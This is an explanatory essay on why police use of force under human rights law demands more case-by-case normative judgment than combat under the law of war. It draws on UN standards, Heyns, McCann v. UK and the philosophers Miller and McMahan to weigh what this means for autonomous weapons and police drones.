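# Why policing demands richer normative judgment than combat from autonomous systems

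## What are the two sets of rules, and which machines are at issue?

An autonomous weapon system is a machine that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human input. Lawyers, philosophers and diplomats have argued about such machines for about two decades, mostly with war in mind. But police also use force, and under stricter rules than armies do. Some lawyers infer that a machine fit for war might still be unfit for policing, because policing requires more judgment about what ought to be done. Whether they are right depends on the two sets of rules and on what the machines can do.

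### Two bodies of law

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It allows the parties to kill each other's soldiers but limits how they do so, mainly to protect people who are not fighting. The main modern text on targeting in wars between states is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I. It gives members of the armed forces the right to take part in hostilities and requires the parties to direct their operations only against military objectives. The same protections apply to both sides, regardless of who started the war or who has the better cause. A soldier may therefore attack an enemy soldier simply for being one, which is called status-based targeting.

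International human rights law (IHRL) protects individuals against the state at all times, and it governs the use of force by police. Its basic rule on this subject is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty: "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, interpreted "arbitrarily" broadly in its 2018 *General comment No. 36*. Under this interpretation, a killing that national law authorises can still be arbitrary if it is unjust, unpredictable, unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate.

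That gives an officer little practical guidance, but two further UN texts add detail. The Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials, which the UN General Assembly (1979) adopted and recommended to governments, allows force "only when strictly necessary" in its third article. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), produced by a crime-prevention congress in Havana, cover firearms, warnings, training and reporting in more detail. Neither text is a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation behind the Geneva Conventions, classes both as soft law in *The Use of Force in Law Enforcement Operations* (2022), but adds that human rights bodies have used them widely to determine whether a state used force arbitrarily. An officer's everyday instructions come from national law and police manuals, which ought to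 conform to the international standards. Under all of these rules, force is conduct-based, meaning that an officer may use it on a person only because of a threat or resistance that the person presents now.

Which rules apply depends on the task, not on who carries it out. Under the commentary to the 1979 Code, soldiers who exercise police powers count as law enforcement officials, and the UN Human Rights Committee extends the same duties to soldiers on law enforcement missions. If an army patrol in an occupied town exchanges fire with an enemy unit in the morning, IHL governs the shooting. If the same soldiers face townspeople throwing stones that afternoon, police standards apply, although the war is still going on. Human rights law also applied during the morning's fighting. The Committee treats the two bodies of law as complementary, and regards lethal force that complies with IHL as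 generally not arbitrary. Where there is no armed conflict, the targeting rules of IHL do not apply, even if the state sends its army.

Real cases are harder to classify than the bakery. Gaggioli (2013), in *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts*, reported on a meeting at which the ICRC gave five scenarios to 22 practitioners and academics from 16 countries. The scenarios were a riot in which fighters mingle with civilians, a lone fighter asleep, a checkpoint, ordinary crime during a war, and detainees who riot or try to escape. The experts had to decide whether each situation belonged to the conduct of hostilities (fighting between the parties, under the targeting rules of IHL) or to law enforcement. International law gives no entirely clear answer. Some scholars hold that the rules on hostilities displace the police rules in an armed conflict. Others hold that the police rules prevail in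 civil wars, because the rules on hostilities there are too imprecise. Others decide by the facts of the case, such as how firmly the state controls the area or how intense the violence is.

The uncertainty has grown more pressing because, as Gaggioli noted, states increasingly expect their armed forces to both police and fight, and civil unrest during a conflict can quickly turn into combat. Someone has to decide which set of rules is in force before a machine can follow either, and may have to decide again soon afterward.

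### Normative judgment

Normative judgment means deciding what ought to be done by weighing reasons and interpreting standards. It differs from classifying facts, which is what a soldier does when checking whether a figure at the edge of a field is wearing the enemy's uniform. Additional Protocol I obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack, so in the standard case there is something to recognise. Smoke and distance can make recognition very hard, but a better camera helps, and the soldier's answer is factually right or wrong.

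Suppose a frightened man is holding a kitchen knife on a staircase, and two officers below him must decide whether to hurt him. Sensor data, such as the distance, the length of the blade, his pulse and each word he has shouted, would improve their decision. But even if they knew everything a sensor could record, they would still have to judge whether the danger he poses is grave enough to justify hurting him, and whether another five minutes of talking is a real alternative or a gamble with a neighbour's life.

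Combat and policing both require classifying facts and weighing considerations against each other. An attack in war is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" in relation to the military advantage, and no instrument can measure whether it is. Police officers must also classify facts, such as whether the object in a man's hand is a knife or a telephone. Enemies in war do not always wear uniforms, and most present-day conflicts involve armed groups whose members live among civilians. The thesis that policing demands richer normative judgment is therefore a comparative claim about how much weighing each job requires and how often.

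### How policing entered the debate

Diplomats in Geneva discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons of war. Because of that setting, they asked whether a machine could tell soldiers from civilians and judge how much harm to bystanders was too much, and they hardly discussed police work.

In 2010, Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on executions (an independent expert who reports on unlawful killings by states), had already urged the General Assembly to consider robotic technologies "especially but not limited to uses for warfare". His successor, Christof Heyns, raised the point with diplomats at a CCW meeting in May 2014. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter that collects the two rapporteurs' texts, includes his talk. Heyns told the delegates that the legal debate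 had "largely left human rights out of the picture". He reviewed the police standards and concluded that human rights law leaves considerably less room for autonomous weapons than IHL does.

Heyns also worried that if the UN Human Rights Council ignored police use of these machines, no one else would address it. In a 2016 report, he pointed out that the UN bodies concerned with weapons and armed conflict do not play the same role for domestic law enforcement. In 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee took the position that, in both war and peace, states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons until someone has shown that using them respects the right to life and other relevant law.

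### Sorting the machines

Much confusion about police robots comes from failing to distinguish who decides to use force from what that force does to a person.

The machines differ in what happens if the human in charge does nothing. A remotely operated system uses no force, because a human at a distance must order every use of it. A supervised system uses force unless its operator overrides it, and a fully autonomous system does so with no operator standing by to stop it. The US Department of Defense counts supervised machines as autonomous weapons, since they too can select and engage targets without further input. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) take this definition as typical of the view that most states and campaigners share. They also point out that it covers missile interceptors and landmines, so an autonomous weapon need not contain any artificial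 intelligence.

Britain's defence ministry formerly used a narrower definition, reserving the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". This allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that such a narrow definition serves a political aim and confuses the discussion. The broad definition is more useful for police machines because it includes devices that apply force without understanding anything. For example, a fixed device that sprays tear gas at anyone who crosses a line does so without anyone deciding that a particular person should be sprayed at that moment.

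Heyns preferred to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and his concern was with autonomy in the functions that release force. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is highly autonomous, but it is not an autonomous weapon if it carries nothing that can harm anyone or if a human orders each release of force.

Weapons are usually divided by effect into lethal and less-lethal. A less-lethal weapon, such as a baton, tear gas, an electroshock device or a rubber bullet, is designed to subdue people with a lower risk of death than a firearm. It can still kill, and the ICRC gives the examples of a plastic bullet fired at close range and riot control agents used in an enclosed space. The ICRC also notes that "force" in police work generally means any constraint on a person, from handcuffs upwards, so the police standards apply to less-lethal machines too.

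They fit poorly into the debate on war. Heyns deliberately left the word "lethal" out of the title of the 2014 talk. Force against people is usually lethal in war, but in policing it is expected not to be. Yet the diplomats in Geneva still discuss *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, and the definition their expert group agreed on in 2026 depends on whether a system can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". It is unclear whether a drone that drops tear gas on a crowd would meet that definition. Either way, the people in the crowd have rights against it, including the right to bodily security.

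### Police machines in 2026

The most widespread police machine is an unarmed camera drone. In "drone as first responder" programmes, which US police have run since 2018, a drone flies from a launch pad to the scene of an emergency call and sends live video to the officers on their way. US rules normally require pilots to keep their drones in sight, so each programme needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration, the national air-safety regulator. By February 2026 more than 1,000 public safety agencies, including fire and emergency services as well as police, held one, according to figures from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, reported by TechSpot. The regulator granted 976 waivers between 2018 and April 2025. It then simplified the procedure and issued more in the next ten months than in the previous seven years.

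These drones also need fewer and fewer people to run them. Newer models launch themselves from rooftop docks and fly to the address, while one operator supervises several. Lawrence (2026), in *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*, reports that Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, predicts agencies will be able to expand without adding an operator for every aircraft. Bry has a commercial interest in this prediction, but products already in service show the same trend.

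Other police robots do physical work under human control. Seattle's police introduced a four-legged robot for their arson and bomb squad in November 2026 (KIRO 7, *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations*, 2026). A sheriff's office in Camden County, New Jersey, steers a similar one with a games controller (O'Mara, *Police robot dog controlled with Xbox controller can help with de-escalation*, 2026). In California, sheriff's deputies used a drone with a magnet to take a weapon from an armed suspect (*California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff*, 2026). Police can also kill with remote-controlled robots. In 2016, Dallas police became the first to kill a suspect with a robot when they ended a standoff with a sniper by detonating explosives it carried (Har and Lauer, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, 2022).

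At the end of 2026, police machines that choose for themselves when to use force on a person were still proposals or pilots, but some of their components already existed. EFF (2025) listed tear gas among the payloads that a police drone can carry. A decade earlier, Heyns described the "riobot", a machine on sale for use against strikers at African mines. Humans still controlled its release of force, but Heyns thought that automating this step would not take major technical work. Legislators have begun to hear the argument for acting before such machines are in regular use. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) starts from the UN debate about war and extends it to police departments.

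Any such machine would probably join existing police drone fleets, whose daily work rarely resembles combat. In Chula Vista, the Californian city whose programme TechSpot cites, an analysis found that police frequently sent drones to calls about homeless people, mental health and loud music.

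## How does a soldier's decision to use force differ from a police officer's?

A soldier aiming at an enemy has to decide whether a particular attack is lawful. A police officer facing an armed man has to decide how to respond, and shooting is one of several options. The law requires necessity, proportionality and precaution in both cases, but these words mean different things in war and in policing, so the two systems are easy to confuse.

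Colombia's defence ministry uses coloured cards to try to prevent the confusion. A Colombian colonel at the expert meeting on which Gaggioli reported described a manual with two sets of rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when and how they may use force. One set, the red card, is for combat, and the other, the blue card, is for law enforcement. The battalion commander decides which card applies. Some soldiers dislike the blue card because they think it gives them too little freedom to fight.

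### The soldier's decision

The soldier's decision is a short series of checks on a proposed attack. The first, according to the ICRC's casebook on the law of war, is that the law must not prohibit the weapon or the tactic. It prohibits poison gas, for example, but not an ordinary rifle.

A soldier may attack enemy combatants, who are members of a state's armed forces, and fighters, whose continuous function in an armed group is to take a direct part in hostilities. He may attack them at any time, even when they are eating or asleep, until they surrender, are captured or are put out of action by wounds. He may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. If he cannot tell whether someone is a civilian, he must treat that person as one. He may also attack military objectives, such as an ammunition store.

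Then the soldier, or more often the commander who orders the attack, checks that the expected harm to civilians and their property is not excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The target's own death does not count against the attack.

Finally, the attacker must take feasible precautions, which means checking that the target is a military one and choosing a weapon and a time that reduce harm to civilians. If a squadron could bomb a depot equally well at noon or at night, and the factory next door is full of workers at noon, the commander should choose night.

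A soldier does not have to check whether a lawful target is dangerous. A pilot, for example, may lawfully kill an enemy driver who is washing an army lorry fifty kilometres behind the front. According to Gaggioli, this is because international humanitarian law presumes that force against a lawful target is necessary, so nobody has to establish it case by case.

### The police officer's decision

Police officers have no such presumption in their favour. Heyns (2014), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, set out what a state must show when its police kill someone. The state bears the burden of proof, and the killing is arbitrary if the state fails to meet any one of these requirements.

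The officer needs a legal basis in a published national law that meets international standards. The officer also needs a lawful aim, such as stopping an assault or making an arrest, and the person must pose an immediate threat, which Heyns defined as one measured in seconds rather than hours.

The officer must then look for a milder option. Heyns divided necessity into three requirements: force must be unavoidable, no greater than the task requires, and directed at a person who presents an immediate threat. In practice, the officer starts by talking and warning, then moves to physical holds, less-lethal weapons, and finally firearms. The officer may skip a step only if it holds no promise of working.

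Proportionality limits how much force an officer may use, even when less force would not work. Suppose only a bullet would stop a thief from escaping with a handbag. Shooting him is "necessary" in the sense that nothing milder would stop him, but it is still unlawful because a handbag cannot justify a probable death. The officer has to let him escape. Heyns reviewed the legislation of 146 countries and found that some laws require minimum force but not proportionality, so police could shoot the thief under those laws.

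Principle 9 of the UN's 1990 Basic Principles sets two thresholds for police use of firearms. Officers may fire at a person to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. They may also fire to arrest someone who presents such a danger and resists, or to prevent that person's escape. In every case, less extreme means must be insufficient. The stricter threshold applies to intentional killing, which must be "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Heyns called this the "protect life" principle and applied it to every weapon designed to kill and likely to do so, including drone missiles. He also regarded any shot at a person as potentially lethal, so aiming at the legs does not lower the threshold.

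The standards are less clear when a threat is grave but not immediate. A gunman who has killed twice and is driving out of town may kill again tonight, though not within seconds. Principle 9 seems to permit officers to shoot to prevent his escape. Heyns's account of necessity would forbid it unless someone were in immediate danger. The ICRC's phrase "imminent or grave" threat is closer to the wording of Principle 9.

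Before firing, officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning, with enough time for the person to obey, unless doing so would endanger the officers or others or would clearly be pointless. Afterwards, they must get medical help to the injured, make sure relatives know, and report to their superiors. If someone has died or been seriously injured, an independent authority must be able to review what happened.

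An earlier duty falls mainly on whoever plans the operation. Heyns argued that by the time an officer is considering whether to shoot, it is often too late to rescue the situation. He therefore wanted states to act "upstream", so that officers face that decision as rarely as possible.

### Where the two decisions part

At the ICRC's meeting, the experts discussed a fighter who is asleep at home with his family, in territory that the government controls. A narrow majority held that the rules on hostilities apply. The army could then kill him if it took precautions and the expected harm to his family was not excessive. Under police rules he is a suspect, and the soldiers would have to try to arrest him. They could shoot only if he threatened someone's life, for instance by reaching for a gun. He can be targeted under the rules on hostilities because he belongs to an armed group, but under police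 rules the decision to shoot depends on what he does when the soldiers come in.

The UN Human Rights Committee applied the police standard to a real case of this kind in 1982. Colombian policemen had lain in wait for suspected guerrillas at a house in Bogotá and killed them, though they were unarmed. The Committee found that the killings violated the right to life. As Gaggioli recounts, it objected that the police had given no warning or chance to surrender, and that the shooting served none of the aims that can justify police force, such as self-defence or arrest.

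A rule based on conduct can also be more permissive, because it allows some force against people whom soldiers may not attack at all. In another of the meeting's cases, a car speeds towards an army checkpoint and does not stop when ordered. The soldiers may fire at once if they know that the driver is a fighter. Otherwise they must presume that he is a civilian, and the experts broadly agreed that the soldiers must then escalate step by step. Many experts derived this requirement from IHL's own rules on doubt and precaution, but others argued that the targeting rules never permit force against a civilian who is taking no part in hostilities, so only police rules could entitle the soldiers to stop the car by force.

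Soldiers generally do not have to try milder means before attacking an enemy fighter. The ICRC holds that they should not kill an enemy whom they could clearly capture at no extra risk to themselves, but Boddens Hosang (2017), in *The Effects of Paradigm Shifts*, replied that this does not reflect what states do or what they accept as law. Police must try milder means first, unless they have good reason to think these would fail. An officer who shoots a man when talking would have worked has used unlawful force, however dangerous the man was.

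Commanders and police officers also weigh different people's injuries. A commander weighs harm to civilians against military advantage, without counting harm to the target. A police officer must consider the suspect's life and health as well as those of bystanders, and weigh them mainly against the injuries that force would prevent. Police must also avoid harming bystanders as far as possible, whereas IHL prohibits only excessive civilian losses.

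Both bodies of law require precautions before anyone uses force. Military commanders must consider civilians when they plan an attack, but their precautions assume the attack will go ahead and aim to spare the people around it. Police precautions are meant to avoid force altogether, and they include how officers are trained and equipped. Human rights law, unlike IHL, can oblige a state to issue less-lethal weapons so that its officers have an option between a verbal warning and a firearm.

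*Hamiyet Kaplan and others v. Turkey*, a 2005 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, shows that the duty to limit force extends to how an operation is prepared. Turkish security forces had killed armed members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party in a raid that turned into a gunfight. According to Gaggioli, the Court found no violation in the shooting itself, but it found one in the preparation, because the forces had no non-lethal weapons and no training in non-lethal arrest, and another in the failure to investigate properly.

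The two bodies of law also differ on when a death must be investigated. Under IHL, a commander need not investigate the death of every enemy fighter, because most of these deaths are lawful. Human rights bodies usually expect an effective investigation each time state agents kill someone.

### The two rules in semi-formal terms

The war rule is a test that a proposed attack passes or fails. Call the attack *a* and its target *x*. Let *C(a)* be the civilian harm that the attacker expects, and *M(a)* the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The attack is lawful only if all four conditions hold:

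1. IHL does not prohibit the weapon or the tactic.
2. *x* is a combatant, a fighter, a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, or a military objective, and is not out of action.
3. *C(a)* is not excessive in relation to *M(a)*.
4. The attacker has done everything feasible to verify condition 2 and to keep *C(a)* low.

The test does not include harm to *x*. Condition 4 requires the attacker to check whether another weapon or another time might lower *C(a)*, but only to protect civilians. If an attack fails the test, it is forbidden, but the test doesn't specify what to do instead. The attacker may carry out an attack that passes but doesn't have to.

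The police rule is a choice among options. Let *G* be the lawful aim and *O* the set of things the officer could do, including talking, waiting and withdrawing. For each option *o*, let *H(o)* be the expected harm to everyone, including the suspect. Let *K* be a cap: the most severe force that the present threat can justify. The officer must then do three things:

1. Strike out every option that has no real prospect of achieving *G*.
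2. Of the options left, take the one with the lowest *H(o)*.
3. Use it only if it stays within *K*. Otherwise, give up *G*, postpone it, or pursue it as well as possible by means that stay within *K*.

The planners have a duty of their own, which is to prepare so that *O* contains mild options with a real prospect of success.

This version departs from the wording of the UN standards in one respect, because they require the least force and *H(o)* measures harm. Harm is more useful to rank by because, as the ICRC notes, the damage a weapon does also depends on how it is used and on whom. For example, an electroshock device that would only knock a healthy man down on a lawn could kill him at the edge of a roof.

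Applying either rule takes more than arithmetic, because no treaty specifies how much civilian harm is excessive, how likely an outcome must be to count as a real prospect, or how many broken arms are as bad as one death. Anyone who applies the rules has to supply those values, and so would a programmer building a system to apply them.

### An armed man on a roof

A man sits on the roof of a block of flats with a rifle across his knees. Families live below him, and people are walking in the street. Officers could clear the street and talk to him, or send up an arrest team with shields and an electroshock device. A marksman could shoot him, or a drone could drop a small explosive charge on him.

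The numbers in the table are invented. For 100 identical incidents, they show how often each response would end the danger and how many people would die or be gravely injured, including when the response fails.

| Response | Ends the danger | Harm to him | Harm to bystanders | Harm to officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the street and talk | 90 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Arrest team | 85 | 20 | 3 | 10 |
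| Marksman's shot | 98 | 95 | 1 | 1 |
| Explosive charge | 99 | 99 | 60 | 0 |

Suppose first that the man is a fighter keeping watch for an armed group in an armed conflict, and that the "officers" are enemy soldiers. The marksman's shot passes the war test. The rifle is a lawful weapon, and the man is a lawful target even though he is aiming at nobody. One civilian casualty in 100 such attacks is hardly excessive for removing a sentry, and no other response puts civilians at less risk. The explosive charge fails because the marksman would achieve the same result with one civilian casualty in 100 attacks instead of 60, so lawyers would not need to settle whether 60 is excessive. The soldiers may talk to the man, but they have no duty to.

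Now suppose there is no war and the man is a tenant of the building, so police standards apply. Assume a response has a real prospect of success if it ends the danger at least 80 times in 100. All four responses meet that threshold, so the police must compare the harm. Adding the last three columns gives 7 casualties for talking, 33 for the arrest team, 97 for the shot and 159 for the explosive charge. Talking has the lowest total, so the police must clear the street and talk. Shooting would also exceed the cap, since the man is not about to kill anyone.

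The result depends on counting his life. If his life didn't count, talking would lead to 3 casualties in 100 incidents and shooting would lead to 2, so shooting would be the better choice.

It also depends on the threshold of 80. If the police required a response that works 95 times in 100, they would rule out both talking and the arrest team, and the shot would be the least harmful response left. Only the cap would then protect the man. The police would have to keep the street clear and go on talking, all night if necessary, even though they considered talking too unreliable.

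Then the man stands up, puts the rifle to his shoulder and aims at a woman who is crossing the street before the police have finished clearing it. The invented numbers change:

| Response | Ends the danger | Harm to him | Harm to bystanders | Harm to officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the street and talk | 15 | 15 | 60 | 5 |
| Arrest team | 10 | 25 | 60 | 20 |
| Marksman's shot | 95 | 95 | 6 | 1 |
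| Explosive charge | 97 | 99 | 62 | 0 |

In the war version, this makes little difference, because the man was already a lawful target while he was sitting down. If he is aiming at one of the soldiers, the military advantage of stopping him is greater, so the attack could be lawful even if it would cause somewhat more harm to civilians.

For the police, the answer is reversed. Only the shot and the explosive charge still reach 80, and the shot does much less harm, with 102 casualties against 161. The man now presents an imminent threat of death, so Principle 9 permits a firearm. On these numbers, nothing else is likely to save the woman, so the marksman may shoot to kill. A shouted warning could get the woman killed, so the marksman may skip it. If the man lowers the rifle before the marksman fires, the marksman may no longer shoot and the first table applies again.

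An officer who only minimised casualties would have decided differently. Talking would now lead to 80 casualties in 100 incidents and shooting to 102, because the marksman hardly ever misses and the man sometimes does. That officer would therefore hold fire and leave the woman at risk. The police rule avoids this because officers first exclude the responses that will not work, and only then compare the harm of the others. They give weight to the suspect's life, but not so much that they must let him kill someone.

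Earlier decisions determined how the police could respond. If they had cleared the street in the first ten minutes, the woman would not have been there. If they had arrived with only pistols, they would have had no arrest team to send and perhaps nobody trained to talk to him.

### Killings in Gibraltar

The leading judgment on such earlier decisions is the European Court of Human Rights' *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). In early 1988, the British, Spanish and Gibraltar authorities knew that the Irish Republican Army (IRA), an armed group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, was planning an attack in Gibraltar. They expected a car bomb at a military ceremony on 8 March. The British government sent soldiers of the SAS, a special forces unit, to help the local police make arrests.

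The soldiers' rules of engagement closely resembled police rules. Soldiers could open fire only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was endangering life or about to do so, and only if there was no other way to prevent it. They had to give a warning unless the delay could cost a life or a warning was clearly impracticable. At the briefings, however, they were told that the bomb would be a "button job", which a suspect could set off by pressing a button on a device hidden in their clothes.

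Three suspects, Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage, entered Gibraltar on 6 March, and Savage parked a car near the site of the ceremony. A bomb-disposal adviser looked at it briefly from the outside, thought the aerial looked out of place, and reported a suspect car bomb, but the soldiers on the street understood that there definitely was a bomb. As they closed in, they saw the suspects make sudden hand movements, took these for attempts to detonate it, and shot all three dead, leaving Savage with sixteen bullet wounds. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car, although the authorities later found their explosives in Spain.

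The Court judged the soldiers and the operation separately. It accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to fire to save lives. A mistaken belief can justify force if the officer holds it for reasons that seem good at the time because, in the Court's view, any other rule would place an unrealistic burden on police and soldiers. In *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom*, a case about a man London police mistook for a suicide bomber, the European Court of Human Rights confirmed that judges should assess those reasons from the officer's own standpoint. So if the rifle on the roof turned out to be an air gun, the marksman would not necessarily have acted unlawfully.

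The European Court of Human Rights did fault the planning of the operation. The authorities had photographs of the suspects, knew their names and aliases, and had an arrest group near the border, yet they let the suspects in. They gave little thought to the possibility that the three had come two days before the ceremony only to look around. They passed guesses to the soldiers as certainties, "thereby making the use of lethal force almost unavoidable". The soldiers were trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead, so the people briefing them should have been especially careful about what they said. By ten votes to nine, the Court held that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life. It awarded the families no damages, because the three had been planning a bombing.

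The Court found that the written rules of engagement reflected the substance of the European standard. The soldiers had adequate rules and honest beliefs, but their killing of three people still breached human rights law because of what others had decided and told them beforehand.

The nine dissenting judges accused the majority of relying on hindsight. They argued that the police might not have had enough evidence to hold the suspects at the border, and that releasing them would have alerted the IRA. They considered it prudent to assume the worst when there might be a bomb in the middle of a town. They also thought chance had played a part, since a police siren may have prompted the movements that led the soldiers to shoot. An inquest jury and the European Commission of Human Rights had already sided with the state.

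The argument about the border seems fair, because either course carried a serious risk. It is harder to excuse the failure to tell the soldiers how uncertain the intelligence was. The dissenters replied that even a suspicion of a bomb would have required the soldiers to act the same way. That may be true of the final second, but soldiers who knew that there might be no bomb could have interpreted a sudden hand movement differently. The close vote reflected disagreement about the facts, since the dissenters also examined how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation but found no failing.

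Most of these questions would not have arisen under the law of armed conflict. If it had applied and the three had been fighters in an enemy force, the soldiers could have attacked them whatever they believed about a detonator, as long as they took care to spare passers-by. Letting the suspects cross the border would have been a tactical decision rather than a legal issue.

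## Why are police held to stricter rules than soldiers?

Whether a police machine should have the same limits as a police officer depends on why officers have them. If the limits come from a duty the state owes the suspect, that duty binds whoever sends the machine. If officers must hold back only because they face less danger than soldiers, the limits might change when the danger changes. Lawyers and philosophers offer at least four reasons for the limits, which don't all lead to the same conclusion about machines.

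### Protection, trial, danger and consent

Heyns (2016), in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, argued that police officers, unlike soldiers, have a duty to protect the public. A man on a roof with a rifle is still a member of the public, so the police owe him protection even while they protect other people from him. An army owes far less to an enemy soldier who can still fight.

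A machine might perform only part of this duty. Heyns warned in 2014 that a remotely controlled armed drone "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do" (UN News, *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*), which includes helping people in need as well as limiting force. He also said that the questions such machines raise on the battlefield "intensify when they are used in ordinary policing" (JURIST, *UN rights expert concerned over drone use in domestic law enforcement*, 2014). By 2016 he had concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement.

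Soldiers protect a public too, and the philosopher Seumas Miller (2016), in *Shooting to Kill*, holds that both professions have a duty to put themselves in harm's way for others. But the person police may have to shoot is one of the people they protect. Their duty to that person seems to come from the state's power over everyone in a place it controls, rather than from citizenship. In a civil war, an army may kill fighters who are citizens of its own state, while police at home may not shoot a foreign tourist any more readily than a local. Basing the duty on state control also fits the view of those scholars who choose between the two sets of rules partly by how firmly the state controls the area.

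A suspect is also someone whom no court has convicted. In *Targeted Killing*, on whether states may kill suspected terrorists, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2012) explained arrest and trial as safeguards against mistakes. They protect innocent people and make defence more effective, because a state that punishes the wrong person leaves the culprit free. In 1973, agents of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, killed a Moroccan waiter in Norway whom they mistook for the leader of the group that had massacred Israeli athletes in Munich. Arresting him would have given him a chance to show who he was.

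Police use of force is not supposed to be punishment. McMahan pointed out that police may kill a violently dangerous person whom they cannot otherwise subdue, even if he is not responsible for his actions and so deserves no punishment. A person's past crimes matter mainly as evidence of what he may do next. A machine with access to criminal records would have to use them in the same way, to judge present danger and never to justify hurting someone for past crimes.

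But no court has convicted enemy soldiers either, and few people think killing them is a punishment. The lack of a conviction explains why police may not punish suspects, but it doesn't explain why soldiers may kill without a trial. One practical reason for the difference is that a soldier's uniform makes mistaken identity less likely. Another, McMahan argued, is that in most domestic cases police can arrest a suspect as effectively as they could kill him, at no greater risk to themselves.

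Soldiers usually face an organised enemy who may attack at any time. In *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004), McMahan uses this to explain why a sleeping soldier can still be a threat, because he is taking part in a continuing attack with many phases. A burglar asleep at home is usually not taking part in any such attack.

This describes the typical case, but there are exceptions on both sides. An army clerk might never fire at anyone. Some criminal gangs are organised, armed and determined to kill, and Miller mentions police squads in India and South Africa that fight gun battles with bank robbers and terrorists. Yet police may not shoot a gang member in his sleep, as they sometimes could if danger were the whole reason for the difference. McMahan would lift the requirement of arrest when a suspect evades capture and further attempts would expose innocent people to very high risk. That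 exception depends on the particular suspect, whereas the law of war lets soldiers attack people because they belong to the enemy's forces.

Police also depend on public acceptance. They need people to report crimes, give evidence and mostly obey without being forced, whereas an army does not need the consent of the soldiers it fights. Autonomous weapons could damage that acceptance even if police never fired them. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard law clinic, predicts that their existence alone would deter people from protesting. It quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power with little actual violence.

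The need for public acceptance is a good reason for a police chief to be careful, but it gives a suspect little protection if the public hates him. When American commandos killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, crowds celebrated across the United States. If a town voted for armed police drones and a majority were pleased with the results, the police would have public acceptance, but they would still owe protection to anyone the drones targeted.

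The duty to protect the suspect is therefore the most secure of the four reasons, since it does not depend on the suspect's popularity or on how dangerous criminals usually are. Miller and McMahan disagree about whether this duty comes from the job of policing or from a morality that also binds soldiers.

### Miller's two institutions

Miller thinks a common view of killing by police is incomplete. On that view, an officer who kills is justified in the same way as anyone else who kills in self-defence or to save another person. Miller starts from the natural rights and duties everyone has, including the right to defend oneself and the duty to defend others. Societies set up institutions to provide goods that people cannot easily secure alone, and these institutions create further rights and duties for those who work in them. Police exist to maintain order and enforce the law, normally by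 arresting people. Armed forces exist to defend the state against armed aggression, normally by killing.

These purposes partly explain why police must take more care to protect bystanders than soldiers do. Protecting people is a main part of a police officer's job, and Miller thinks it usually matters more than making an arrest.

Miller also thinks that police officers keep the right to decide whether to use lethal force, whereas soldiers give it up once they are fighting a war. A soldier's superiors decide whether he uses lethal force against enemy combatants, as long as their orders are lawful. The police marksman watching the roof may have a commander beside him, but he must still judge for himself whether to shoot.

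This gives some support to Heyns's view that judgments about force require more personal involvement under human rights standards than in combat. When an army commander activates an autonomous weapon, the decision to kill stays roughly where Miller already places it, with a superior, but a police commander who does so is replacing the officer who was supposed to decide for himself on the spot.

Miller argues that using such weapons is wrong in principle even in war, because the military rules on necessity, proportionality and sparing civilians depend on one another. For example, whether an attack on a bridge would cause excessive civilian deaths depends on how much the attack matters, which in turn depends on what other units are doing. Nobody can settle each question separately and program the answer. He adds that moral properties cannot be reduced to the physical properties that a sensor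 detects.

That last step seems too quick. A soldier's eyes also detect only physical things, such as a raised rifle, yet he somehow reaches a moral judgment. Miller would need to show why no machine could do the same, particularly one that learned from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. His argument is stronger against a machine with fixed rules, and it would also apply to such a machine in policing, where officers must also weigh necessity and proportionality together.

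Another problem is that the jobs of police and soldiers change. Miller himself notes that some police forces have become more like armies and that police have served on peacekeeping missions. If the job determines the rules, a man at a checkpoint may have more or less protection depending on why the government sent the people who stopped him. It is hard to see why his moral claim not to be killed should vary in this way, though the distinction may be convenient for lawyers.

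### McMahan's single morality

McMahan (2022) holds that the same basic moral principles govern war and policing, although the law has separate rules for each. In *Targeted Killing in Morality and Law*, he writes, "Just war is, in effect, a form of police action."

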